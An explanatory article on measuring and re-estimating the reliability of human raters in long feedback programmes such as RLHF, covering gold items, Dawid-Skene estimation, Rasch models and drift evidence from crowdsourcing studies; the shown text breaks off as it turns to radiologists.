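# How human raters change over long feedback programmes, and how to re-estimate their reliability

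## What does it mean to measure a rater's reliability?

Rater reliability is how far other people can depend on one person's labels, scores or comparisons. Companies that train and test AI models pay people to judge what the models write, and they often keep a *reliability estimate* for each rater, which is a number or small table of numbers that helps them decide who stays in the programme and how much each vote counts. Some of these programmes run for months. A study of coral-reef image classification found that its participants improved with practice, so an estimate from the first week may no longer describe the same person half a year later. Whether it does depends partly on what the estimate measures, because several different quantities are called reliability.

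### The work that raters do

Much of this paid judgment is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, raters pick the better of two answers to a question, and developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

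The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and developers usually take the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}.$$

Any habit the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, can pass through the reward into the finished model. Random error is common too. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

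The other job is red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US standards agency NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. With a language model, this mostly means writing prompts meant to draw out false or harmful replies. A red teamer produces attacks, which work or fail, so the measures below fit red teaming less directly than they fit rating. But someone still has to judge whether each reply was harmful, and that person is a rater in the ordinary sense.

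### Accuracy, consistency, agreement and severity

Suppose three raters each sort ten chatbot answers into harmful and acceptable. Experts have determined that answers 1 to 4 are harmful and the other six are acceptable. Raters A and B both flag answers 1 to 7 as harmful, while rater C flags 1, 2, 3 and 5. A week later, the raters get the same ten answers again without warning. A repeats every judgment. B now flags answer 8 instead of answer 7. C now flags 1, 2, 4 and 6.

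| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share matching the experts, first round) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Consistency (share unchanged in the second round) | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement (average match with the other two, first round) | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Answers flagged, where the experts flag 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Rater C is the most accurate of the three but scores lowest on both consistency and agreement, so a company that screened raters by either measure would drop its most accurate one.

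The bottom row shows *severity*, a rater's tendency to judge the same work more harshly than others do. All the mistakes A and B make in the first round are false alarms. C makes one false alarm and one miss, which cancel out in the count. In *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018) separate severity from erratic marking by modelling the quality a marker perceives in an essay as the sum of the essay's true quality, the marker's bias, and random noise whose spread differs from marker to marker. A harsh marker has a negative bias, while an erratic one has wide noise but may be fair on average. An examination board that knows a marker's bias can subtract it, but can reduce the noise only by having more markers read the same essay.

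### Gold items and agreement

The simplest way to estimate a rater's accuracy is to slip in *gold items*, whose correct answers experts have fixed in advance, and count how many the rater gets right. If a rater gets 80 out of 100 right, the usual 95% interval for their underlying accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%, so two raters who score 76 and 84 may well be equally accurate. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an interval of 74% to 86% for a score of 80 out of 100, which is too narrow.

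*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for gold items in preference data. The right answer should be highly certain, and the item should look like ordinary work, so that raters cannot save their effort for the test. But items with an undisputed answer are probably easier than the rest, so a high score on them shows that a rater is paying attention but is little evidence of how that rater handles close calls.

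Gold items also reflect the biases and errors of whoever wrote the key. Zupanc and Štrumbelj object to treating senior markers' scores as the truth, because there is no evidence that senior markers are unbiased or much more consistent than their colleagues. If the key contains noise, some of it will look like error in the other raters' scores.

Where no answer key exists, companies can measure how often a rater agrees with colleagues. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. If two raters are each 80% accurate on a two-way task and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 4% of items, and those mistakes will count as agreement. Raters who lean the same way, like A and B above, will agree on wrong answers far more often.

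Scores that correct for chance agreement can be low even when raters agree on most items, if most labels fall into one class. These scores subtract the agreement expected from random labelling from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest value that difference could take. When 95% of labels fall into one class, random labelling in those proportions produces about 90.5% agreement, so two raters who agree on 90% of items score about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

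Preference rating makes the problem harder still, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* replaces accuracy with η, the share of items to which a rater gives real attention. On the rest, the rater picks an answer at random. If an expert labels the same items, the chance that rater and expert agree is (1 + *c*η)/2, where *c* measures how strongly the two lean the same way on average. On close calls, *c* is near zero, so agreement hardly depends on η.

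The alternative is the *hidden repeat*, an item shown to the same rater twice without notice. In the same model, the chance that the rater repeats an answer is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. Suppose δ = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, roughly its value when the rater and the expert both favour the same answer by 72 to 28. A rater with η = 0.9 then agrees with the expert 59% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.6 agrees 56% of the time. It would take thousands of items to establish that difference. On hidden repeats, the same two raters repeat their answers about 90% and 77% of the time.

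That is an advantage, but it depends on inattentive raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would score 100% on hidden repeats.

### Inferring the truth and the raters together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each person's error rates without an answer key. In its motivating example, several doctors take a history from the same patient and record different responses, and nobody knows the true one.

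The method describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives, for each true class, the probability that the rater gives each possible answer. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix can show that a rater catches nearly all harmful answers but also flags many acceptable ones. Here $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater *j* answers *l* when the true class is *k*, and $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true class is *k*. Both the matrices and the true classes are unknown, so the algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true classes, often the majority vote, and uses it to estimate a first set of matrices. It then alternates between two steps.

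One step holds the matrices fixed and works out how probable each true class is for each item, given the answers $y_{ij}$ that the item received:

$$T_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

The other step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the matrices by counting. It takes the items rater *j* labelled that probably belong to class *k* and calculates the share that the rater called *l*.

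$$\theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_{i \text{ labelled by } j} T_{ik}}$$

Each share $\pi_k$ is the average of $T_{ik}$ over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which it overrules the majority. Class 1 makes up 20% of items and class 2 the other 80%. Two raters answer "class 1" and a third answers "class 2". The two in the majority are mediocre: they answer "class 1" for 75% and 65% of true class 1 items, but also for 40% and 30% of true class 2 items. The dissenter recognises 90% of class 1 items and 80% of class 2 items. Multiplying out gives

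- class 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- class 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so the probability of class 1 is only 11%, despite two votes out of three. Class 1 is rare, and the dissenter would seldom have missed it.

The method is still in everyday use, now on language models as well as people. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models that classify code comments, using 400 human gold labels to start the calculation.

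Its weak point is the assumption that raters make their mistakes independently once the true class is given. The ten chatbot answers above show what happens when they don't. If the algorithm starts from the majority vote, A and B always form the majority, so the counting step gives both of them perfect matrices. The next round of label probabilities matches their judgments again, and the calculation stops with the two severe raters rated as flawless and C, the most accurate of the three, at 70%. Only gold items, or more raters with different habits, could correct this.

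### Turning an estimate into a voting weight

Once each rater has an estimated accuracy, a company can do better than one person, one vote. For two-way questions the best rule has been known since Nitzan and Paroush published it in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out its conditions: the raters err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each rater's accuracy *p* is known. Code the two answers as +1 and −1. A vote from a rater with accuracy *p* then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Independent votes multiply, logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the right decision is whichever answer has the larger total weight, where each rater's weight is

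$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rater with 50% accuracy has weight 0, so their vote has no effect. Accuracies of 70%, 80% and 95% give weights of 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94, so one rater at 95% outvotes three at 70% who all choose the opposite label. Below 50%, the weight is negative and the vote counts for the other label. This is sensible because a rater who is reliably wrong is informative. Dawid and Skene's label step reduces to this rule when there are two equally common classes and each rater errs equally often on both.

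In practice nobody knows *p*, so the score on gold items is usually used instead, and the uncertainty in that score carries over to the weight. The rater with 80 out of 100, whose accuracy might be anywhere from 72% to 88%, has a weight somewhere between 0.94 and 1.99. A rater who happens to get every gold item right gets an infinite weight and overrules everyone else. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cruder weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which can never become infinite but also cannot take full advantage of one outstanding rater.

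### Skill and difficulty

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the items were. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (Santos-Fernandez and Mengersen, 2020) illustrates this with volunteers who identify animals in photographs from the Serengeti. Some species look very similar, such as Grant's gazelle and Thomson's gazelle, and some cameras take worse pictures. A volunteer who gets the gazelles will score lower than an equally skilled one who gets easier animals. Dawid and Skene's model does not account for this, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, because it treats all items of the same true class as equally hard.

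Item response theory, which grew up around educational testing, separates the two. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each rater an *ability* and each item a *difficulty* on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

When a rater's ability equals an item's difficulty, the rater has a 50% chance of being right. A rater of ability 1 is right 73% of the time on items of difficulty 0 and 88% of the time on items of difficulty −1. A rater of ability 0 is right 73% of the time on items of difficulty −1. So two raters can have the same accuracy but differ by a full unit of ability if one of them rated easier items.

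Where the Rasch model holds, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty. The ideal voting weight therefore depends on both the rater and the item, and any single weight per rater is a compromise between that person's easy and hard items.

Under the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero on very hard items, but someone who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. Santos-Fernandez and Mengersen use a fuller model, with a floor for guessing and a slope for how sharply each item separates strong raters from weak ones. It reduces to the Rasch model when the floor is 0 and the slope is 1.

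The formula also uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale's zero point, for example by setting one reference rater's ability to zero. This is harmless in a single round of data, but a rater whose ability is fixed at zero over several months can never appear to improve.

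### What has to stay constant

All these estimates treat a rater's reliability as fixed. The gold score pools answers from different days as though the rater were equally accurate on each. The hidden-repeat formula uses a single η for all items. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists "constant behavior" among the assumptions of Dawid and Skene's model, next to independent errors. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, had already called the assumption of constant performance a problem in earlier models, and built one in which ability can change over time. The static versions remain attractive because pooling more answers narrows the interval, which is useful as long as the rater's reliability doesn't change.

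Raters may judge better with practice or worse with boredom, and they can grow harsher without becoming any less skilled. A sustained change of this kind, in either direction, is called *drift*. In preference work, the preference itself could drift, and Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts what a rater prefers.

A rater's accuracy may change because the items change, even if the rater does not. Lambert describes preference data arriving in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical small contract, and developers want comparisons between answers from recent versions of their model. As the model improves, obvious mistakes presumably become rarer and the answers in each pair closer in quality, which makes them harder to judge. A rater whose ability stays at 1 will fall from 73% to 62% correct if the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5.

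The standard of correctness may also change. Annotation projects routinely revise their guidelines after a trial round, measure agreement, and revise again, and Lambert describes goals and methods that narrow during the first weeks of a contract. Suppose new guidelines say that a reply with a clear safety warning no longer counts as harmful. A rater who keeps flagging such replies becomes less accurate without changing how they rate. If nobody updates the gold items, the raters who follow the new guidelines score lower instead.

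An accuracy score cannot distinguish these cases, and it may not change at all. If practice raises a rater's ability from 1 to 1.5 while the items become harder by 0.5, the score stays at 73%.

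## What did the study of improving image classifiers find?

When researchers treat a rater's ability as constant, they usually do so for convenience. Santos-Fernandez and Mengersen made this assumption in their Serengeti model because most citizen science projects are short, but they acknowledged that it fails when participants learn. In *Increasing trust in new data sources* (2023), Santos-Fernandez, Vercelloni and colleagues let ability change over time in a study of photographs from the Great Barrier Reef. They estimated that the average participant's chance of a correct answer had risen by about 12% by the fifteenth day of work.

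### Paid workers and coral photographs

The paper uses the term "citizen science", but the participants in this experiment were paid workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for money. The team paid them 10 US cents per image and expected each image to take about a minute, which comes to $6 an hour. Participants reported earning more than the US minimum wage of $7.25, so they must have averaged less than 50 seconds per image. Commercial raters are also paid, so in this respect the study is closer to their work than most citizen science is.

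The team selected 514 photographs from two research surveys to cover a range of reef communities and cameras. Reef scientists had already labelled 40 to 50 points on each image, and the team treated those labels as correct. To qualify, workers read an 11-page guide and then took a test of five images with one marked point each, on which they needed three correct answers. Someone choosing at random among the five categories would pass about 6% of the time.

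Workers who qualified received images in random order and labelled 15 points on each, mainly as hard coral, soft coral, algae, sand or other. The team allowed up to 70 classifications per image. That makes at most 539,700 labelled points, but Santos-Fernandez and colleagues report 614,160 and do not explain the excess.

It is also unclear how long the experiment lasted. *Correcting misclassification errors in crowdsourced ecological data* (Santos-Fernandez, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 212,910 points from the same experiment, which 157 workers had labelled between 14 January and 12 February 2020. The 2023 paper has almost three times as many points but doesn't give dates or the number of workers, so the team may have kept collecting data after February.

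The task was hard. When the team scored the labels only as "hard coral" or "not hard coral", individual workers were right on 62.6% of points. Only a third of the points were hard coral, so a worker who never reported any would have scored 66%. Workers could still partly distinguish hard coral, reporting it on 64% of the points where it was present and 38% of those where it was absent. Soft coral was the hardest to label, because workers often mistook it for hard coral, and sand was the easiest.

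Combining the workers' answers improved accuracy. A simple majority vote was right on 73% of points. When the team kept only the more able half of the workers and weighted their votes by ability, accuracy rose to 78–79%.

### One learning curve for everyone

To estimate ability, Santos-Fernandez and colleagues used a relative of the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. They added a term for learning, φ:

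$$P(\text{correct}) = \eta_k + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_k(\theta_i + \varphi_t - \beta_k - \beta_l))}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of worker *i*, which never changes. The learning term $\varphi_t$ depends only on how many days the worker has worked, from *t* = 1 to *t* = 15, and is the same for everyone. A worker's second day is the second day on which they classified anything, even if it came two weeks after the first. The two β terms are the difficulty of the point and the difficulty of the camera that took the picture. The guessing floor $\eta_k$ and the slope $\alpha_k$ work as in the Serengeti model.

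The team fixed the zero point of the scale at the average participant's ability, but φ still lets that participant improve.

The estimates of φ rose with the number of days worked, and a straight line fitted to them had a slope significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.019). For the average worker, this meant a roughly 4% higher chance of a correct answer by the fifth day, 8% by the tenth and 12% by the fifteenth.

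The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, and the worker starts at the overall accuracy of 63%, the chance of a correct answer rises to 75%. On the log-odds scale, which is the scale of ability, that is a gain of

$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} - \log\frac{0.63}{0.37} \approx 1.10 - 0.53 = 0.57.$$

If the 12% is a relative increase, the worker goes from 63% to about 71%, a gain of 0.34 in log-odds. This is only a rough estimate of the effect, because 63% is the average over all days, not the first-day score.

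A gain of 0.57 adds fewer percentage points for a worker who is already good. It would take a worker from 80% to 88%, or from 90% to 94%. It is also small compared with the differences between workers, whose abilities the team plotted on an axis running from −6 to 3.

The model assumes that all raters improve along the same curve, but the study did not test this. The assumption matters a great deal to a company that scores its raters. If everyone gains the same amount by the same day, raters who started together keep their order, and a first-week ranking remains correct. Mistakes would then come from comparing a newcomer's score with a veteran's first-week score, or from dismissing people who fall just short of a fixed cut-off on day one. But a gain of 1.14 for half the workers and none for the rest would produce much the same average curve as a gain of 0.57 for everyone, and it would soon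 make the first-week ranking wrong.

The team left the learning term out of its voting weights. Each worker's weight was proportional to exp($\theta_i$), so a worker's vote counted as much on the first day as on the fifteenth.

### Why people with more experience score higher

A simpler test for learning is whether people who have done more work are more accurate. Snapshot Serengeti, the project behind the animal photographs, has plenty of data for this. According to *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, more than 28,000 volunteers classified 1.51 million of its images, and an average of 27 people looked at each one.

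Margaret Kosmala, an ecologist who worked on Snapshot Serengeti, compared the accuracy of volunteers with different amounts of experience twice in 2013. In the project's *Better with Practice*, she grouped about 5,000 volunteers by how many images they had classified in one season. Those who had classified about 14 images were right 86% of the time, and those who had classified about 1,400 were right 93% of the time. She concluded that volunteers get better with experience.

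Her second analysis, Snapshot Serengeti's *Better with experience*, used 4,084 images that experts had also classified. Volunteers with one classification in this set averaged 78.4%, those with two averaged 78.5% and those with three averaged 81.6%. The average over all 5,096 volunteers was 88.6%. Individual scores varied widely around the trend. One volunteer with 512 classifications scored 81.4%, while the best score Kosmala reports, 95 out of 96, came from someone with far fewer classifications.

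Kosmala was more cautious this time because the images were a random sample from one season. A volunteer with only one classification in the sample might already have classified hundreds of other images. Kosmala planned to count each volunteer's earlier classifications next.

That would have fixed one problem, but both analyses also compare different people, and people who are good at a task may be more likely to keep doing it. Suppose half the volunteers in a project are always 80% accurate and leave after 10 tasks, while the other half are always 92% accurate and stay. The volunteers who did more tasks would be more accurate, even though nobody had learned anything.

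| | Tasks 1 to 10 | Task 11 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who leave early | 80% | – |
| Volunteers who stay | 92% | 92% |
| Average of those still working | 86% | 92% |

The average rises by six percentage points because the weaker half has left. This is a gain of 0.63 on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the whole improvement in the coral study. A graph like Kosmala's, which groups people by their total number of tasks, would show a larger difference, from 80% to 92%. Selection can also hide learning, for instance if the most skilled people get bored and leave first.

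Experimental evidence suggests that the work itself affects how long people stay. Zooniverse's *no animals present* (2016), a post from the platform that hosts Snapshot Serengeti, describes a test in which volunteers who saw fewer blank images ended their sessions sooner. If blank images are easier than the rest, volunteers who see many of them will stay longer and score higher. This cannot explain Kosmala's figures, because she used only images that contained an animal, but it shows that the people who remain in a programme are not a random sample of those who joined.

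### What the constant ability term controls for

The coral study is much better protected against this problem because its model gives each worker their own ability term, $\theta_i$. The model therefore estimates learning mainly by comparing workers with themselves on other days. In the example above, it would give the two halves different values of θ, about 1.39 and 2.44 on the log-odds scale, and φ would stay roughly flat. If weak workers left the coral study early, that alone should not have produced much of a rise.

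The protection is not quite complete. The model assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for workers with few answers towards the group average. It will therefore slightly overestimate the ability of a weak worker who leaves after one day, and wrongly attribute some of their mistakes to the effect of the first day. This effect is probably small because each image yielded 15 answers.

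A single θ cannot represent workers who learn at different speeds. Suppose half the workers gain 0.04 per day and work all fifteen days, for a total gain of 0.56. The other half never improve and leave after the fifth day. From day six onwards, only the learners provide data for estimating φ. The shared curve would rise by about 0.52, nearly the full gain of those who stayed, although half of all recruits gained nothing. This pattern of dropout seems quite likely in practice, since people who feel they are improving have more reason to come back. Santos-Fernandez and colleagues do not report how many workers reached the fifteenth day.

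Removing poor workers may have had a similar effect. The team monitored quality to keep low-quality participants out, and the 2020 paper by Santos-Fernandez and colleagues excluded anyone below 40% accuracy on the calibration images. Removing people who were bad throughout does little harm, because θ accounts for them. But someone who began well and then stopped paying attention would also be more likely to fall below the cutoff. Excluding such people removes evidence of decline and makes the remaining group appear to improve more.

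The statistical test is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. The team fitted a line to the estimates of φ as though they were measurements, but each estimate has a margin of error, and the later ones are presumably based on fewer workers. The errors are also correlated, because the same workers' θ values are used in all the estimates. The published graph groups the days in threes, so the line may have been fitted to only five points. A more direct test would have used the model's uncertainty to calculate the probability that φ was higher at the end than at the start.

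### Practice, instructions and feedback

Suppose the rise is real, at least for the workers who stayed. Several things could have caused it besides practice.

Easier images probably don't explain the improvement, because the team assigned images at random and the model adjusts for the difficulty of each point and camera. Workers probably weren't remembering earlier answers either, since the 2020 paper describes a random sequence in which no worker saw the same image twice.

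Better instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation for the improvement. The guide that both papers cite has a file name dated 3 February 2020, almost three weeks after data collection began. Santos-Fernandez and colleagues also mention that comments they received during the study helped them improve the training. If workers got a clearer guide partway through, those on their tenth day would have been more likely to have read it than those on their first. The model includes each person's number of working days but not the calendar date, so its estimate of the effect of experience would include the effect of the new guide.

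A randomised comparison would have separated these explanations. The team could have randomly assigned workers to either two weeks of practice or none, then tested both groups in the same week on the same images, with the same guide. The team would still have had to follow up the workers who dropped out.

Workers probably didn't find out which of their answers were right. Virtual Reef Diver's *Help guide*, written for the reef-monitoring project that ran the experiment, tells participants to label all 15 points, submit them and move on to the next image. It doesn't mention any grading. The 2023 paper mentions closing a "feedback loop" by sharing performance measures with participants, but it is not clear whether the team did this during the experiment. Vercelloni, Santos-Fernández and Mengersen (2023), in *Virtual Reef Diver*, list better feedback to participants among their plans. Mechanical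 Turk also lets employers refuse to pay for poor work, which would have shown a worker that something was wrong, but not which points they had mislabelled.

If there was no marking, the workers must have improved in some other way. They could reread the guide, which shows dead coral covered in algae and several kinds of soft coral that beginners mistake for hard coral. They also saw many more examples of each category, and they may have become more careful. Care seems to have mattered, since the most able quarter of workers took longer per image than the less able half, even though everyone was paid by the image.

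Vercelloni and colleagues describe the result more strongly than the original paper does, saying that participants improve "after only a few images". The original analysis counted days of work, not images, and the estimated gain by the fifth day was only about 4%.

Even fifteen days gave workers little practice. If no worker saw an image twice, each classified at most 514 images. At a minute each, that is about eight and a half hours, or roughly one full shift for a commercial rater. The study therefore covers the period when people are still getting used to a task and would be expected to learn fastest. If the fitted line continued for a hundred working days, a worker who began at 63% would reach about 99%, which is hard to believe on images where living coral, soft coral and algae look so alike. The improvement must level off at some point, but the study ended too early to show when.

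## Do crowd workers and volunteers elsewhere improve, decline or stay the same?

The coral study gave each worker at most about a day of practice. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers for much longer and found that their accuracy hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence that a first-week reliability estimate can stay valid for months.

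### Nine million labels

The team had about nine million labels from three jobs that were part of building a large collection of annotated photographs. In one job, workers picked out part of a photograph and described it in a phrase. In another, they wrote questions about a photograph and answered them. In the third, they checked whether other workers' questions and answers made sense. The describing job ran for nine months and the other two for three months each. A few people did most of the work, and the busiest 1% of describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

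Hata and colleagues looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours, and compared their work at the start with their work at the end. There was no answer key, so the team judged the work against the majority vote of other workers.

| Job | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | −0.50 |
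| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | −0.08 |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | +0.09 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. It puts the changes on the same scale as the coral workers' gain, which was somewhere between 0.34 and 0.57.

The describers had almost no room to improve. Hata and colleagues call their decline of 1.3 percentage points insignificant, but it raised the error rate from 2.1% to 3.4%. When accuracy is this high, even a small drop can greatly increase the number of mistakes.

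The other two groups did have room to improve. A gain as large as the coral workers' would have taken the checkers from 88% to between 91% and 93%, but they only reached 89%. Some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable, because questions like "why is the man angry?" often split the vote. But the simplest explanation is that the workers had little left to learn, since most adults have looked at everyday scenes all their lives, while few have had to tell soft coral from hard coral.

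A majority vote can hide mistakes that workers share, so Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. They also sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority matched the old one on 99.3% of them. The majority vote therefore seems to have been a sound standard, at least for items this easy.

A more serious limit is that the results cover only people who stayed. Just 6% of the question writers and 5% of the checkers reached 100 tasks. Anyone who got bored, did worse and left after 50 tasks is missing from the table. A company that wants to know about its long-serving raters may not mind this, but it can't assume that a new recruit will be equally steady.

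Some things changed without affecting accuracy. Checkers got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Describers and question writers became more repetitive. About 7% of the describers ended up relying on stock phrases that would be true of almost any picture, and these still counted as correct.

### How well do the first five tasks predict the rest?

Average accuracy can stay steady while some workers improve and others decline. In each of the three jobs, the typical worker's accuracy changed by just over 3 percentage points between start and finish, although the averages moved by only about 1. Some of the individual change is luck, because a worker's score varies even when their underlying accuracy doesn't.

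Hata and colleagues also tested whether early work predicts later work. For question writers with at least 200 tasks, they used each person's average accuracy on the first five to predict their accuracy over the final tenth. The predictions were off by 3.4% on average, compared with 6.9% when assuming that everyone would perform at the group average. The first five tasks, about 20 minutes of work, were therefore enough to halve the error.

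This is impressive, but weaker evidence that workers stay the same than it looks. Each task produced 14 questions with answers, so five tasks gave 70. If a worker's true accuracy is 88% and mistakes don't come in clusters, chance alone will make a prediction from 70 answers wrong by up to about 3.5 percentage points on average. The five-task prediction was therefore about as good as it would have been if nobody had changed.

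But longer samples should then have done much better. With 200 tasks, luck should account for an error of no more than about 1.6 points, but the actual error was 3.0 points. When Hata and colleagues instead fitted a curve that let each worker's accuracy shift and then level off, the error fell to 1.4 points. They chose that curve because many workers improved briefly over their first few tasks. But a few bad tasks at the start would barely affect an average over 200, so some workers probably kept changing after those first few tasks.

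### Do workers aim for the pass mark?

Workers' accuracy might stay steady because they have learned how accurate they need to be to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions and hid three gold items in every batch of 58. They rejected work when a worker's score on the last 30 gold items fell below a threshold, unless the worker got all three in the current batch right. They randomly assigned each worker a threshold of 96% or 70%, and let only some workers see their score.

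The threshold made no significant difference to accuracy. The four groups averaged between 93.3% and 95.2%, even though some workers needed only 70%. The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it.

Many of the workers who missed the 96% threshold may have been good. On 30 items, that threshold allows only one mistake, and a worker who is always 95% accurate will make two or more 45% of the time. The experiment also can't show much about change over months, because fewer than 10% of the workers reached the fiftieth task, a little over three hours in.

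### Six months on a commercial platform

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. They published six million labels from the crowdsourcing platform of NetEase, a Chinese technology company, where 2,413 people answered about a million multiple-choice questions over roughly six months. A typical question shows three pictures of hand gestures and asks which is the odd one out. The platform releases questions in sets of a single type, and workers usually finish a set within a day or so.

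Wang and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on individual sets with their overall accuracy and found some differences larger than 0.5. For example, a worker who is right 90% of the time overall might be right less than 40% of the time on a particular set. The researchers take this as a sign that one overall figure is not enough.

The figure may have little to do with changing ability. A worker who answers only two questions in a set, both incorrectly, scores zero on that set. The sets also differ in type and presumably in difficulty, and the comparison doesn't adjust for either.

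The team also measured autocorrelation, or how closely a series of scores resembles its own recent past, for two workers with more than 50,000 labels each. For both, accuracy on one set correlated with accuracy on the next few at above 0.3, so good sets tended to follow good sets. Slowly drifting ability would produce this pattern, but so would a platform that released several easy sets in a row. Two workers out of 2,413 is also a very small sample.

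The methods for inferring correct answers provide a better clue. Wang and colleagues ran ten of them, plus a simple majority vote, on the whole dataset and then on each set separately. Nine of the ten did better on the separate sets, even though each run had far less data. The accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method rose from 94.8% to 95.2%. The accuracy of ZenCrowd, which gives each worker a single reliability score, rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, cutting its errors by about 30%.

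Differences in question type don't explain most of this. When the team split the data by type but not by set, ZenCrowd reached only 95.4%, and Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than on the whole dataset. So something also varies between sets of the same type, which could equally be the workers' ability or the difficulty of the questions. In either case, a score from recent, similar work seems more useful than a lifetime average. Wang and colleagues do not report whether workers tended to improve or decline.

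### An estimate that moves by itself

Sometimes an apparent change in raters comes only from the way their skill is estimated. Dickinson, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe Clump Scout, a project in which 20,999 volunteers marked bright clumps of young stars in pictures of galaxies. The team estimated three "skill parameters" for each volunteer, and all three rose steadily as volunteers saw more pictures.

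The graph seems to show volunteers getting worse rather than learning, because all three parameters measure error. They are a volunteer's chance of marking something that isn't a clump, the chance of missing a real one, and how far the marks scatter.

They may not be changing at all. The method assumes that every new volunteer misses 10% of clumps, and it gives this assumption the weight of 50 observations. The estimated miss rate is then approximately

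$$\frac{50 \times 0.1 + \text{clumps missed}}{50 + \text{clumps seen}}.$$

If a volunteer misses 40% of clumps throughout, the estimated miss rate starts at 10%, rises to 15% after 10 clumps and 25% after 50, and reaches 34% after 200, even though the volunteer has not got worse. The estimated false-alarm rate changes even more slowly because its starting assumption has a weight of 500.

A starting assumption like this is useful because it stops a newcomer's first two mistakes from ruining their score. But a company that used one and plotted its raters' scores over time would see nearly all the scores drift. To find out whether a rater had really changed, the company would have to estimate their accuracy separately for each period.

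The right-hand side of the Clump Scout graph also represents very few people. The median volunteer looked at three pictures, and only 176 volunteers looked at more than 200.

Results from other volunteer projects are mixed. Simpson and colleagues found drift among the volunteers of Galaxy Zoo Supernovae. *Cross-Project Analysis of Volunteers' Scientific Observation Skills* (Del Bianco, Peterman and colleagues, 2023) found that in three wildlife projects, returning volunteers named the right species 87% of the time and first-season volunteers 71%. Like the Snapshot Serengeti figures, these compare different people. One project leader told the researchers that volunteers had not really improved at identifying animals while they got no feedback, so the project had added it.

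### Radiologists over the years

Radiologists who read screening mammograms are a useful comparison, because they do the same difficult task for decades and later diagnoses show whether they were right. When a mammogram looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests.

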